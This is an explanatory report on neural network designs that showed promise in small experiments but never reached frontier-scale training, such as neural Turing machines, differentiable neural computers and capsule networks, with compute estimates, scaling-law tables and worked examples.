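# Neural network architectures that looked promising at small scale but never reached frontier training

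## What counts as reaching frontier training

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models whose designs are public. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google published it in June 2017. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whose training run was one of the largest of any kind up to that date. The design had gone from first paper to frontier scale in about three years, and people who forecast how fast a future design might take over rely on that case.

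Since 2014, researchers have published neural Turing machines, capsule networks, forms of attention that need less computation, models that look up passages in a text database, and networks built around very long filters. All of these did well in small experiments, but most never became the core of a leading general-purpose model, at least in their original form. A forecaster might take a figure of three years from the transformer, but how to account for the other architectures depends on how many of them failed. Counting the failures requires the same test of success for every case.

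### What an architecture is

A network's architecture specifies which operations it applies to an input, in what order, and where the parameters enter. Data, training method and the amount of computation are separate choices. For example, *What comes after transformers?* (Schneider, 2024), a survey of deep-learning designs, describes GPT-3 as nearly identical in structure to GPT-2, with more than 100 times the parameters. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI changed the training method by training on example answers that people wrote and on their rankings of the model's outputs. The architecture stayed roughly the same throughout. In practice, a laboratory that adopts a new architecture often changes its data and training recipe in the same release, and outsiders then struggle to tell which change was responsible for the results.

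Before 2017, the usual design for text was the recurrent network, which reads one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. At step t it computes h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t), where x_t is the new token and f is the same learned function at every step. Generating text this way takes little compute, because the network needs only its latest state, however long the text has become. Training is harder, because step 1,000 cannot start until step 999 has finished, which wastes chips that can do thousands of operations at once. Schneider also lists the problem of vanishing gradients, in which the training signal for an early token fades as it passes back through the steps in between.

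A convolutional network slides a small learned filter along its input. The output at each position is a weighted sum of neighbouring inputs, y_t = w_0·x_t + w_1·x_{t−1} + … + w_k·x_{t−k}, with the same weights at every position. The network can compute all positions at the same time, so training is fast. Its main weakness is that a filter three tokens wide covers only three tokens, so the network must stack many layers to connect distant words. Convolutions came from image recognition, where neighbouring pixels carry most of the information, and were later applied to text.

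The transformer connects every token to every other token directly, through attention: each token takes a weighted average of information from the others. For each token the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key vector. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, the match between one token's query and another's key. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying by V takes the average. If a token's weights on three others come to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its output is 0.7 of the first value plus 0.2 of the second plus 0.1 of the third. A layer runs several of these operations side by side and then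 passes each token through a small ordinary network. The formula ignores word order, so the model adds information about position separately.

During training, a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage in parallel. However, the number of attention scores grows with the square of the passage's length, from a million for a thousand tokens to a trillion for a million tokens. Several architectures meant to replace the transformer were designed to avoid this quadratic growth.

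### Training compute and scaling curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual convention covers the final training run only. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* follows it, and leaves out the experiments that a laboratory runs beforehand. For most models a simple estimate will do:

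training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The estimate tends to be low because it leaves out computing the attention scores and any reinforcement learning after the main run.

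A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's loss as a function of compute, parameters or data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. The curve is typically a power law, L = a·C^(−b), where C is compute and a and b come from the fit. With b = 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. This power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so people feel able to extend it. Many published fits also add a constant floor.

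The line describes only one architecture, though. A new design has its own values of *a* and *b*, and small experiments determine *a* much more precisely than *b*. For example, a hypothetical baseline might follow L = 3.30 × (C/10¹⁹)^(−0.050), and a hypothetical challenger L = 3.15 × (C/10¹⁹)^(−0.045).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Baseline loss | Challenger loss | Compute the baseline needs to match the challenger |
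|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 3.30 | 3.15 | 2.5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 2.62 | 2.56 | 1.6 times as much |
| 10²³ | 2.08 | 2.08 | about the same |
| 10²⁵ | 1.65 | 1.69 | 0.64 times as much |
| 10²⁷ | 1.31 | 1.38 | 0.40 times as much |

A team working at 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP can accurately report that the challenger saves more than a third of the compute. A laboratory that relied on that report and trained the challenger with 10²⁷ FLOP could have matched the result with the old design using 40 per cent of the compute. The lead already shrinks between the first two rows, but the exponents differ by only 0.005, and a couple of noisy small runs could not reliably detect so small a difference.

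A technique's advantage can also grow with scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines, also with made-up numbers, a technique that is 1.1 times as efficient as the standard one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Small trials would understate its benefit and a laboratory might well drop it, so the fact that nobody scaled up a design doesn't show that the design is bad.

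### The strict rule

Under the strict rule, a design reaches frontier training when someone uses it in a general-purpose training run with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run at the time. A design's lag is the time from the first paper on it to its first frontier training run.

By this definition, the transformer took about three years to reach frontier training. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates that the largest language models caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind around mid-2020, which is consistent with GPT-3. The lag would be shorter if language models were compared only with one another, since GPT-2 was already large for a language model in 2019. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts five years because it uses ChatGPT, the first commercial success, as the endpoint. The choice of endpoint changes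 the lag by two years for the transformer, the best-documented case, so a lag quoted without its endpoint means very little.

The compute needed for a frontier run also rises over time. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the record for training compute increases tenfold in about 17 months. An architecture whose training compute grows more slowly than this falls further behind the frontier, even if its runs get larger every year.

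As of December 2026, there are two candidates for the largest known training run. A summary page from Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article, gives nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. The higher figure is plausible, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. But both figures are outside estimates, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size.

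DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026 with a new attention design that compresses earlier tokens, misses the strict bar by a wide margin. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Only the active parameters count towards the estimate, because the model is a mixture of experts, in which a learned router sends each token through a small part of the network. With about 32 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion, or roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute and a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's. The model would have needed some 170 trillion tokens to come within a factor of ten of Grok 4, so the exact token count hardly affects the result.

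Some of the most capable closed models may also miss the bar, which is about 10²⁶ FLOP once GPT-6 Astra is included in the record. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov lowered that guess in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, but noted that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more.

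Errors of this kind are hard to avoid because developers disclose so little. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searched for benchmark scores at least as high as those of models known to have exceeded that threshold. Compute estimates based on scores are too high for models with more efficient architectures, the ones that matter most in a study of architectures, because these models reach the same scores with less compute.

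### The open-weight rule, and the cases nobody can settle

Applying the strict rule requires knowing a run's compute and architecture, and closed laboratories publish neither. Schneider found no official technical specification for GPT-4, no official account of the architecture of Anthropic's Claude models, and few details for Google's Gemini. Developers who publish their architectures mostly release their weights too, and if DeepSeek is any guide, they train with far less compute. The strict rule alone would therefore yield very few successes for recent years, in large part because of secrecy.

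This report therefore uses a second, looser test, the open-weight rule. Under it, a design succeeds if it, or a direct descendant, is a core part of a leading model with downloadable weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention design passes because the model performs well enough to count as leading among models anyone can download. Hugging Face calls its general benchmark results competitive but short of the best. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, it scored 67.9, ahead of two other Chinese models (66.7 and 63.5) and behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (75.1).

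The looser, open-weight rule depends on judgements about what counts as "leading", "core" and "direct descendant", and a generous reader can find a descendant of almost any design. Meeting this rule also doesn't show that a design would hold up with fifty times more compute, which the crossing curves above put in doubt. The strict rule sets a numerical threshold, but there is little evidence for judging which designs meet it, while the evidence available for the open-weight rule comes from smaller runs. Still, if a design meets only the open-weight rule, a serious developer has been willing to use it in a flagship model, which is considerably stronger evidence than a small experiment provides.

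Neither rule settles every case, because a design with no published frontier run may have failed, or a closed laboratory may be using it without saying so. For example, the newsletter Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the model of that name as "lightly looped", which presumably means that it runs some of its layers more than once on the same token. Researchers have published looped transformers since at least 2018. If the description is right, another old idea has reached frontier training after about eight years, though no paper confirms it. Such cases are best recorded as "unknown", because counting them all as failures would make new designs look less likely to succeed than they are.

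### What "promising at small scale" means

A design counts as promising at small scale if its inventors published experiments showing a gain over a strong baseline of its time. In 2014 that meant a good recurrent network for text or a good convolutional network for images, and by about 2019 it meant a well-tuned transformer. Schneider uses a looser standard and includes ideas that "seem promising despite not achieving state-of-the-art results". That is reasonable for a survey of ideas, but it would fill a list of failures with designs that never had much evidence behind them.

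xLSTM, a 2024 redesign of a classic recurrent network, is a fairly typical example of small-scale testing. Schneider calls its results promising but says they come mostly from models of around 1.3 billion parameters and need to be checked on larger ones. Training a model of that size on 300 billion tokens would take about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 400,000 times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

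## Neural Turing machines and differentiable memory, from 2014

In 2014 the usual network for long sequences was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent design from 1997 with learned gates that control what its hidden state keeps. An LSTM uses its hidden state for both computation and memory, so more memory requires a larger hidden state. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, pointed out that the parameter count grows with the square of the memory size.

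A conventional computer separates its processor from its memory. The processor can apply the same procedure to data at any address, and memory can be added without replacing the processor. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind gave a neural network the same separation. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, but the researchers expected a separate memory to make simple algorithms much easier to learn from examples.

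Jason Weston and colleagues published a related design, memory networks, in the same month. A memory network's store already holds the relevant text, such as a paragraph, and the network only queries it to answer a question. A neural Turing machine also learns what to write, where to write it and what to erase.

### One read and one write

The machine has a controller, which is an ordinary neural network (either an LSTM or one with no state of its own), and a memory matrix M with N rows. At each step the controller receives the current input and whatever it read from memory at the previous step. Its outputs steer one or more read heads and write heads. Each head has a weighting w, a list of N non-negative numbers that add up to one, and a read returns the weighted average of the rows:

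r = Σᵢ w(i) M(i)

A neural Turing machine reads a weighted average of its memory locations. This average changes smoothly as the weights change, so gradient descent can adjust where the network reads just as it adjusts the rest of the network. Memory of this kind is called differentiable. An ordinary computer reads exactly one address at a time, and gradient descent can't adjust that choice because an address can't change by a small amount.

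The head computes its weighting in four stages. It starts with content addressing, which compares a key vector k from the controller with every row:

w_c(i) = exp(β cos(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β cos(k, M(j)))

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The controller also outputs β, and a high β concentrates the weight on the best match. An interpolation gate g, between 0 and 1, then mixes the result with the head's weighting from the previous step:

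w_g = g w_c + (1 − g) w_prev

Next, a shift moves the focus along the rows, wrapping round at the end. The controller outputs a distribution s over the allowed moves, for example one row back, no move and one row forward:

w_s(i) = Σⱼ w_g(j) s(i − j)

Repeated shifts blur the focus, so the last stage sharpens it with an exponent γ of at least 1:

w(i) = w_s(i)^γ / Σⱼ w_s(j)^γ

A write uses a weighting of the same kind, an erase vector e and an add vector a. Each row first loses some of its old content and then gains some of the new, with the multiplication by e working element by element:

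M_new(i) = M(i)(1 − w(i)e) + w(i)a

In a small example, the memory has three rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the head was on row 2 at the previous step. The controller outputs the key (1, 0) with key strength β = 5, interpolation gate g = 0.9 and sharpening exponent γ = 3. The shift puts 0.9 on moving one row forward and 0.1 on staying put. The write uses the same weighting, with erase vector e = (1, 1) and add vector a = (0.5, 0.2).

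| Row | Memory before | Content weight | After gate | After shift | After sharpening | Memory after the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.876 | 0.788 | 0.175 | 0.014 | (0.993, 0.003) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.006 | 0.105 | 0.720 | 0.983 | (0.491, 0.214) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.003 | (0.600, 0.798) |

The key matches row 1, the shift moves the focus down one row, and the read returns (0.016, 0.985), which is nearly the content of row 2. In effect, the head finds a cue and retrieves the item stored after it. The write replaces almost all of row 2 but also changes rows 1 and 3 a little. Every read and write touches the whole memory, which is harmless with three rows but takes a great deal of computation with a million.

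### Copying, recall and sorting

Graves and colleagues tested the design on small algorithmic tasks with random binary data. For some tasks, they also used longer inputs than any in training to see whether the network had learned a procedure or only a range of cases.

In the copying task, the network saw a sequence of 1 to 20 eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it. After training, the neural Turing machine copied sequences of length 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120 it made one serious error, outputting a vector twice and shifting everything after it back by one place. The LSTM copied well up to length 20 but broke down quickly beyond that. The pattern of reads and writes showed that the neural Turing machine stored each vector in the next free row, jumped back to the start and read the rows out in order, much as a programmer would.

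In the associative recall task, the network saw a list of items, then one of them again as a cue, and had to output the item that had followed it in the list. Training used lists of 2 to 6 items. The version with a stateless controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and its average error on lists of 15 was still under one bit per sequence. It learned the task within about 30,000 training examples, whereas the LSTM hadn't fully learned it after a million. The successful network combined a content lookup with a shift of one row, as in the worked example.

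In the sorting task, the input was 20 vectors with priorities, and the target was the 16 with the highest priorities, in order. The neural Turing machine clearly beat the LSTM here too, although the stateless controller needed eight heads, and the researchers reported no test on longer lists. In a variant of the copying task, the network had to repeat a sequence a given number of times, up to ten in training. When the number was higher than ten, it kept copying the sequence but failed to count the repetitions correctly and did not stop at the right point.

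The networks were tiny even by the standards of the time. The copying network with a stateless controller had 17,162 parameters, while the LSTM it beat had about 1.35 million, so the gain didn't come from size, at least on this task.

### The differentiable neural computer

*Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) listed three faults in their neural Turing machine. Nothing stopped one block of stored data from overwriting another. The network couldn't free rows that were no longer needed. And if a write head jumped to a distant row, the order of the writes before and after the jump was lost. Their new design, the differentiable neural computer, kept content addressing but replaced the shift with two bookkeeping systems.

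One of these tracks how far each row is in use, as a number u between 0 and 1. A write raises a row's usage, and after a read the controller can lower it again to release the row. To find space, the system sorts the rows from least to most used and gives the row in place j the weight

a(j) = (1 − u(j)) × u(1) × u(2) × … × u(j − 1)

If three rows have usages of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, their weights are 0.9, 0.01 and 0, so new data goes almost entirely to the emptiest row. The controller sets the mix between this weighting and a content lookup, which would update an existing row instead.

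The other system is the temporal link matrix L, which records order. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if row i was the next one written after row j. With w as the current write weighting and p as a running record of the row written last, each write updates the entries by

L(i, j) ← (1 − w(i) − w(j)) L(i, j) + w(i) p(j)

for i ≠ j. Multiplying a read weighting by L moves it to whatever the network wrote next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back. A read head can thus replay a list in order even if its entries lie scattered across the memory.

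For a memory of N rows, the matrix has N² entries. The largest memory that Graves and colleagues needed in 2016 had 512 rows, which requires about 262,000 entries, while a million rows would require a trillion. They also found that an approximation keeping only a few links per row made no visible difference on a copying test.

"Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory" (2016) reported results for the differentiable neural computer on bAbI, a set of computer-generated short stories with questions of 20 kinds and a vocabulary of about 150 words. In a typical story, John walks into the playground and picks up a football, and the question is where the football is. A single network trained on all 20 kinds had a mean error of 3.8 per cent and failed 2 of them, where failing means more than 5 per cent errors. The best earlier result for a single network, from a later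 version of memory networks, was 7.5 per cent with 6 failures.

In the more striking graph experiments, the researchers trained the network on random graphs, each described as a list of connections, and then tested it without retraining on part of the London Underground map. It followed seven-step routes correctly 98.8 per cent of the time and found shortest paths of four steps 55.3 per cent of the time. On an invented family tree, it worked out four-step relations, such as a maternal great-uncle, with 81.8 per cent accuracy. The best LSTM they found reached 37 per cent on the easiest lesson of the easiest graph task after almost two million examples.

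These results depended on a curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty, which the researchers called essential for every task except bAbI. In the DeepMind blog post *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) described the aim as machines that could learn to form and navigate complex data structures on their own. The experiments did not rule this out, but the largest used a memory of a few hundred rows, and the researchers wrote that real-world data would require thousands or millions.

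### The cost of a larger memory

A soft read or write accesses every row of memory, so the computation per step grows in proportion to the memory's size. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) called this a significant disadvantage in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, arguing that slow models can't train on the large datasets that difficult problems require.

Storage was a worse problem, because gradient descent works backwards through the sequence and needs the contents of the memory at each step. A simple implementation therefore keeps a full copy of the memory for every step. Rae and colleagues found that, over 100 steps, a neural Turing machine with 64 rows of memory needed about 30 megabytes, and one with 64,000 rows needed more than 29 gigabytes. With a million rows, a single forward and backward pass took 12 seconds.

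Zaremba and Sutskever tried a memory tape whose head sits on one cell and can move left, move right or stay put, so the computation needed for each access doesn't depend on the tape's length. Because discrete moves have no gradient, they trained them by reinforcement learning, which samples moves at random and makes the ones that lead to good answers more likely. The network learned to reverse a sequence and to copy one several times, but they described the model as very difficult to train and able to solve only relatively simple problems.

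Rae and colleagues proposed sparse access memory, which can still be trained by gradient descent but accesses only a few rows at each step. It reads the four or eight rows most similar to the key, using a search index that finds them in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. It writes to the rows just read or to the row that has gone unused for longest. Since each step changes little, training can log the changes and undo them one by one during the backward pass instead of storing a copy of the memory at every step. With a million rows, a forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds, about 1,600 times faster than with a Neural Turing machine. A 100-step run with 64,000 rows needed about 8 megabytes beyond the initial memory.

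This version also learned. With a memory of two million rows, it trained on associative recall sequences more than 4,000 steps long. Another run trained on lengths up to 10,000 and still did much better than chance at 200,000. Applying the same method to the differentiable neural computer gave the best bAbI result of the group:

| Model | bAbI error, best run (%) | bAbI error, average of 15 runs (%) | Kinds of question failed, best run |
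|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0 | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 17 |
| Neural Turing machine | 17.5 | 26.6 ± 3.7 | 13 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 5.2 | 12.8 ± 4.7 | 4 |
| Sparse access memory | 4.1 | 11.5 ± 5.9 | 2 |
| Sparse differentiable neural computer | 2.9 | 6.4 ± 2.5 | 1 |

By late 2016 there was a working way to reduce the computation a large memory requires, but it didn't lead to a large model. Hardware may be one reason. Rae and colleagues ran all their timings on a desktop computer's CPU, with a controller of only 100 hidden units. GPUs speed up large dense multiplications much more than scattered lookups, so the method's speed-up would probably have been smaller on the machines that laboratories use for large training runs.

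### Unstable training

The table also shows how much the results depended on luck. On average, the original neural Turing machine was barely better than the LSTM on bAbI, even though bAbI was the test closest to ordinary language and was extremely easy by later standards. The differentiable neural computer's average error was more than twice that of its best run. A laboratory can pick the best of 15 small runs, but can't repeat a run that uses most of its chips for months that many times.

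Several groups tried to make the differentiable neural computer more reliable. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, wrote that the model was meant to be a general problem solver but was hard to apply to new tasks in practice. Their slimmer version varied less between runs and set a new record on bAbI. They described its results on questions about real CNN news articles as "passable". *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) reports that the original model had an error of 9.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12.6, on the simplest bAbI task, where one sentence contains the answer. The best modified version reduced this to zero.

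Some of the trouble with neural Turing machines came from numerical errors. Faria and Candido Junior (2026), in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, traced one failure to the sharpening formula. A moderately large exponent can make every weight round to zero, and the formula then divides by zero. Computing it with logarithms avoids the problem. But even with this fix and a better starting state, only 35 per cent of their neural Turing machines learned a task well enough to get every longer test case right.

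### Training one step at a time

Like other recurrent networks, a neural Turing machine has to process its input in order. Its controller needs the result of the last read, which depends on earlier writes, which depend on earlier reads. Adding hardware does not shorten this chain. This was hardly a disadvantage in 2014, since the LSTM had the same limit, but it became a severe one once the transformer arrived.

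In February 2026, Faria and Candido Junior removed the step-by-step dependency by making the heads' actions depend only on the current input. A head can still shift, but it can't search by content, and nothing it reads affects where it or any other head goes next within the layer. Its position is then the sum of its earlier shifts, blurred by the shift weights. Such sums can be grouped in any way, so a computer can process both halves of a sequence at the same time and then combine the results. This method, called a parallel scan, also works for the memory contents, which follow v_t = α_t v_{t−1} + β_t with every α and β known in advance.

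The models had roughly 220,000 to 300,000 parameters and were tested on six synthetic tasks, including reversing a string and adding binary numbers. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols, and test inputs had 41 to 120. For each task, at least one run of the parallel version and one of the original got every test answer right. The best transformer reached 65 per cent on its best task, and no LSTM got above 14 per cent. The parallel version scored perfectly in 55 per cent of runs, against 35 per cent for the original. However, its failures were more abrupt, and its average accuracy was slightly lower, at 93 per cent against 97 per cent.

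The model ran 3.6 to 18.5 times faster than the original. The largest gain was on the longest input, 65,536 elements, which took 0.28 seconds instead of 5.2. These timings are for running a trained model on an input that is already complete, so they don't carry over to generating text, where each token depends on the one before. The training examples included intermediate steps, and Faria and Candido Junior expect the model to struggle where such steps are missing.

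The advantage that Graves and colleagues reported in 2014 has therefore held up. A small network with a writable memory handles much longer inputs than a small transformer trained on the same examples. But nobody has shown that this advantage helps to predict ordinary text. The parallel version has only 260,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has nearly 700,000 times as many.

### What attention kept

The idea arguably survived through content addressing. A content read in a neural Turing machine is nearly the same operation as a transformer's attention. The controller's key acts as the query, and each memory row serves as both key and value. Attention also differs slightly in using a scaled dot product instead of cosine similarity and in having no separate β for the controller to set.

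This resemblance isn't evidence that the transformer's attention came from the neural Turing machine. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had published a form of attention for machine translation some weeks before the neural Turing machine appeared, and Graves and colleagues cited it as an important precursor. Rae and colleagues list that translation model, memory networks and the neural Turing machine together as sources of content-addressable memory. The transformer would very likely have used soft lookup even if nobody had built a neural Turing machine.

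The transformer did not adopt learned writing, which was the new part. Each token adds its own key and value at every layer, and later tokens can read them but never change them. Because the model never reuses a slot, it doesn't need to erase or look for free space, and because it gets the order of the tokens from position information, it doesn't need a link matrix. However, the keys and values it rereads as it generates text, called the KV cache, grow with every token, and the model has no way to remove entries it no longer needs.

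The main obstacle to scaling the neural Turing machine seems to have been the loop in which a read determines the next write, more than soft lookup or writable memory. The transformer kept soft lookup but removed the loop. Within a layer, its keys and values depend only on the layer below, so it can compute all of them at once. The parallel version from 2026 kept writable memory and dropped content lookup, and it also became fast by removing the loop. The need to read every row is a less likely explanation, because a transformer does a similar amount of work when each new token attends to all the earlier ones.

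No known frontier run has used a neural Turing machine or a differentiable neural computer, so under the strict rule the original design still hasn't reached frontier training after twelve years. Attention doesn't help it meet the open-weight rule either, because attention came first and so can't be a descendant. A better candidate for a descendant would be a recurrent design that rewrites a memory as it reads and can still train in parallel. Faria and Candido Junior name two, DeltaNet and Titans. Lookup memories inside language models, such as Engram, have more in common with retrieval.

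## Capsule networks, from 2017

In 2017, convolutional networks were the standard design for recognising images, and most used pooling. A pooling layer divides the output of the previous layer into small patches and passes on one number for each. In max-pooling, the most common kind, that number is the largest value in the patch. If an eye detector responds strongly somewhere in a two-by-two patch, the next layer receives that response but not its position within the patch. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts but discards the position of each part relative to the others.

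Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Google, had wanted to replace this scheme for years. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argued that convolutional networks also cope badly with new viewpoints. These networks apply the same detectors at every position, so they handle changes in position easily. Changes in rotation, size, stretch and skew are harder because the network needs extra detectors or training images for each combination, and ten settings of each give 10,000 combinations.

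A capsule is a group of neurons whose vector output represents one object or part. The vector's length gives the probability that the object is present, and its direction gives the object's pose (position, size, orientation and so on). Suppose one capsule represents a nose and another a face. Multiplying the nose's pose by a suitable matrix predicts the face's pose. If the camera moves, both poses change together but the matrix stays the same. A network that has learned the matrix from a few viewpoints should therefore be able to use it for others.

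Capsules were also meant to form a different tree of parts and wholes for each image. The same curved stroke might belong to a 6 in one picture and an 8 in another. The capsules and matrices are fixed after training, but the network recomputes the strength of the connections between parts and wholes for every input.

### Routing by agreement

Sabour and colleagues set these strengths with a procedure called routing by agreement. Each lower capsule i multiplies its output u_i by a learned matrix to predict the output of each upper capsule j:

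û_ij = W_ij u_i

A coupling coefficient c_ij determines how much of this prediction reaches capsule j. The coefficients come from scores b_ij, which start at zero, and those of each lower capsule add up to one:

c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σₖ exp(b_ik)

The upper capsule adds up its weighted predictions, s_j = Σᵢ c_ij û_ij. A squashing function then keeps the direction of the sum but brings its length below 1, so that the length can serve as a probability:

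v_j = (|s_j|² / (1 + |s_j|²)) × (s_j / |s_j|)

Finally, the procedure increases each score by the agreement between prediction and result, which is their dot product:

b_ij ← b_ij + û_ij · v_j

and the next round starts with new coupling coefficients. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds, since more tended to overfit the training data.

For example, a network might have two lower capsules, for a triangle and a rectangle, and two upper capsules, for a house and a boat. The lower capsules make similar predictions for the house but nearly opposite ones for the boat.

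| Connection | Prediction | Coupling, round 1 | Agreement, round 1 | Coupling, round 2 | Coupling, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle to house | (2, 1) | 0.50 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Rectangle to house | (2, 0) | 0.50 | 1.57 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Triangle to boat | (0, 2) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Rectangle to boat | (1, −2) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

In round 1, the house's sum is (2, 0.5), with length 2.06, which the squashing function reduces to 0.81. The boat's predictions mostly cancel, leaving a sum of (0.5, 0), whose length the function reduces to 0.20. For both shapes, the dot product is then higher for the house than for the boat. By round 3, the house has a length of 0.94 and the boat 0.004, so the network detects a house.

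The network was small, with two convolutional layers that turned a 28 × 28 image into 1,152 primary capsules of eight numbers each. Routing connected these to ten digit capsules of 16 numbers each. Routing linked only these two layers of capsules, so the tree had two levels. During training, a decoder also learned to reconstruct the image from the correct digit's capsule. Changing one of that capsule's 16 numbers then changed the reconstruction in a recognisable way, for example by making the digit wider.

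### Matrix capsules

*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaced several parts of this design. Each capsule now had a 4 × 4 pose matrix and a separate number for the probability that its object was present, so capsules no longer needed the squashing function. The matrix also needed only 16 weights per connection, whereas a vector of 16 numbers needs 256.

The new routing procedure treats predictions as points and finds tight clusters using expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method. It alternates between fitting a bell curve to the predictions assigned to each upper capsule and reassigning each lower capsule towards the upper capsules whose curves best fit its predictions. After about three rounds, an upper capsule with a tight cluster becomes active. Hinton and colleagues preferred this to the earlier measure of agreement, which hardly distinguished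 a good match from a very good one.

### Results on small images

The two papers reported the following test errors:

| Test | Capsules, 2017 (%) | Matrix capsules, 2018 (%) | Convolutional baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Two overlapping digits | 5.2 | – | 8.1 |
| affNIST (distorted digits) | 21 | – | 34 |
| smallNORB (toys from many angles) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
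| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10.6 | 11.9 | – |

The MNIST result attracted attention because the capsule network had 8.2 million parameters, compared with the baseline's 35.4 million. But MNIST has only 10,000 test images, so the gap between their error rates, 0.25 and 0.39 per cent, is 14 images. Routing contributed little to this gap. Without the decoder, the error rate was 0.35 per cent with three rounds of routing and 0.34 per cent with a single round, which leaves all the couplings equal.

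Routing mattered more for overlapping digits, where the error was 7.5 per cent with one round and 5.2 per cent with three. For affNIST, Sabour and colleagues trained both networks on digits that had only been shifted, then tested them on digits that had also been rotated, stretched or skewed. They stopped training when both networks reached about 99.2 per cent on ordinary digits, so general accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference on distorted ones.

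The smallNORB result was the best evidence for capsules. Hinton and colleagues lowered the error to 1.4 per cent by averaging over several crops of each image, against a previous record of 2.56 per cent. Their model had 310,000 parameters, compared with 4.2 million in their convolutional baseline. In a harder test, they trained both models on a narrow range of camera angles and tested them on others. When the models were matched in performance on familiar views, the capsule model had an error rate of 13.5 per cent on new views and the baseline had 20 per cent.

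CIFAR-10 was the only test in the table with everyday photographs, and the 10.6 per cent error required seven networks working together. Sabour and colleagues noted that convolutional networks had achieved about the same error when researchers first applied them to the dataset. They blamed the varied backgrounds, because a capsule network works best when it can account for everything in the image.

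Hinton and colleagues likened the state of capsule research to that of recurrent networks for speech recognition in the early 2000s. They considered the idea promising but thought it still needed many small improvements to beat a mature technology. They planned to build an efficient version and test much larger models on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

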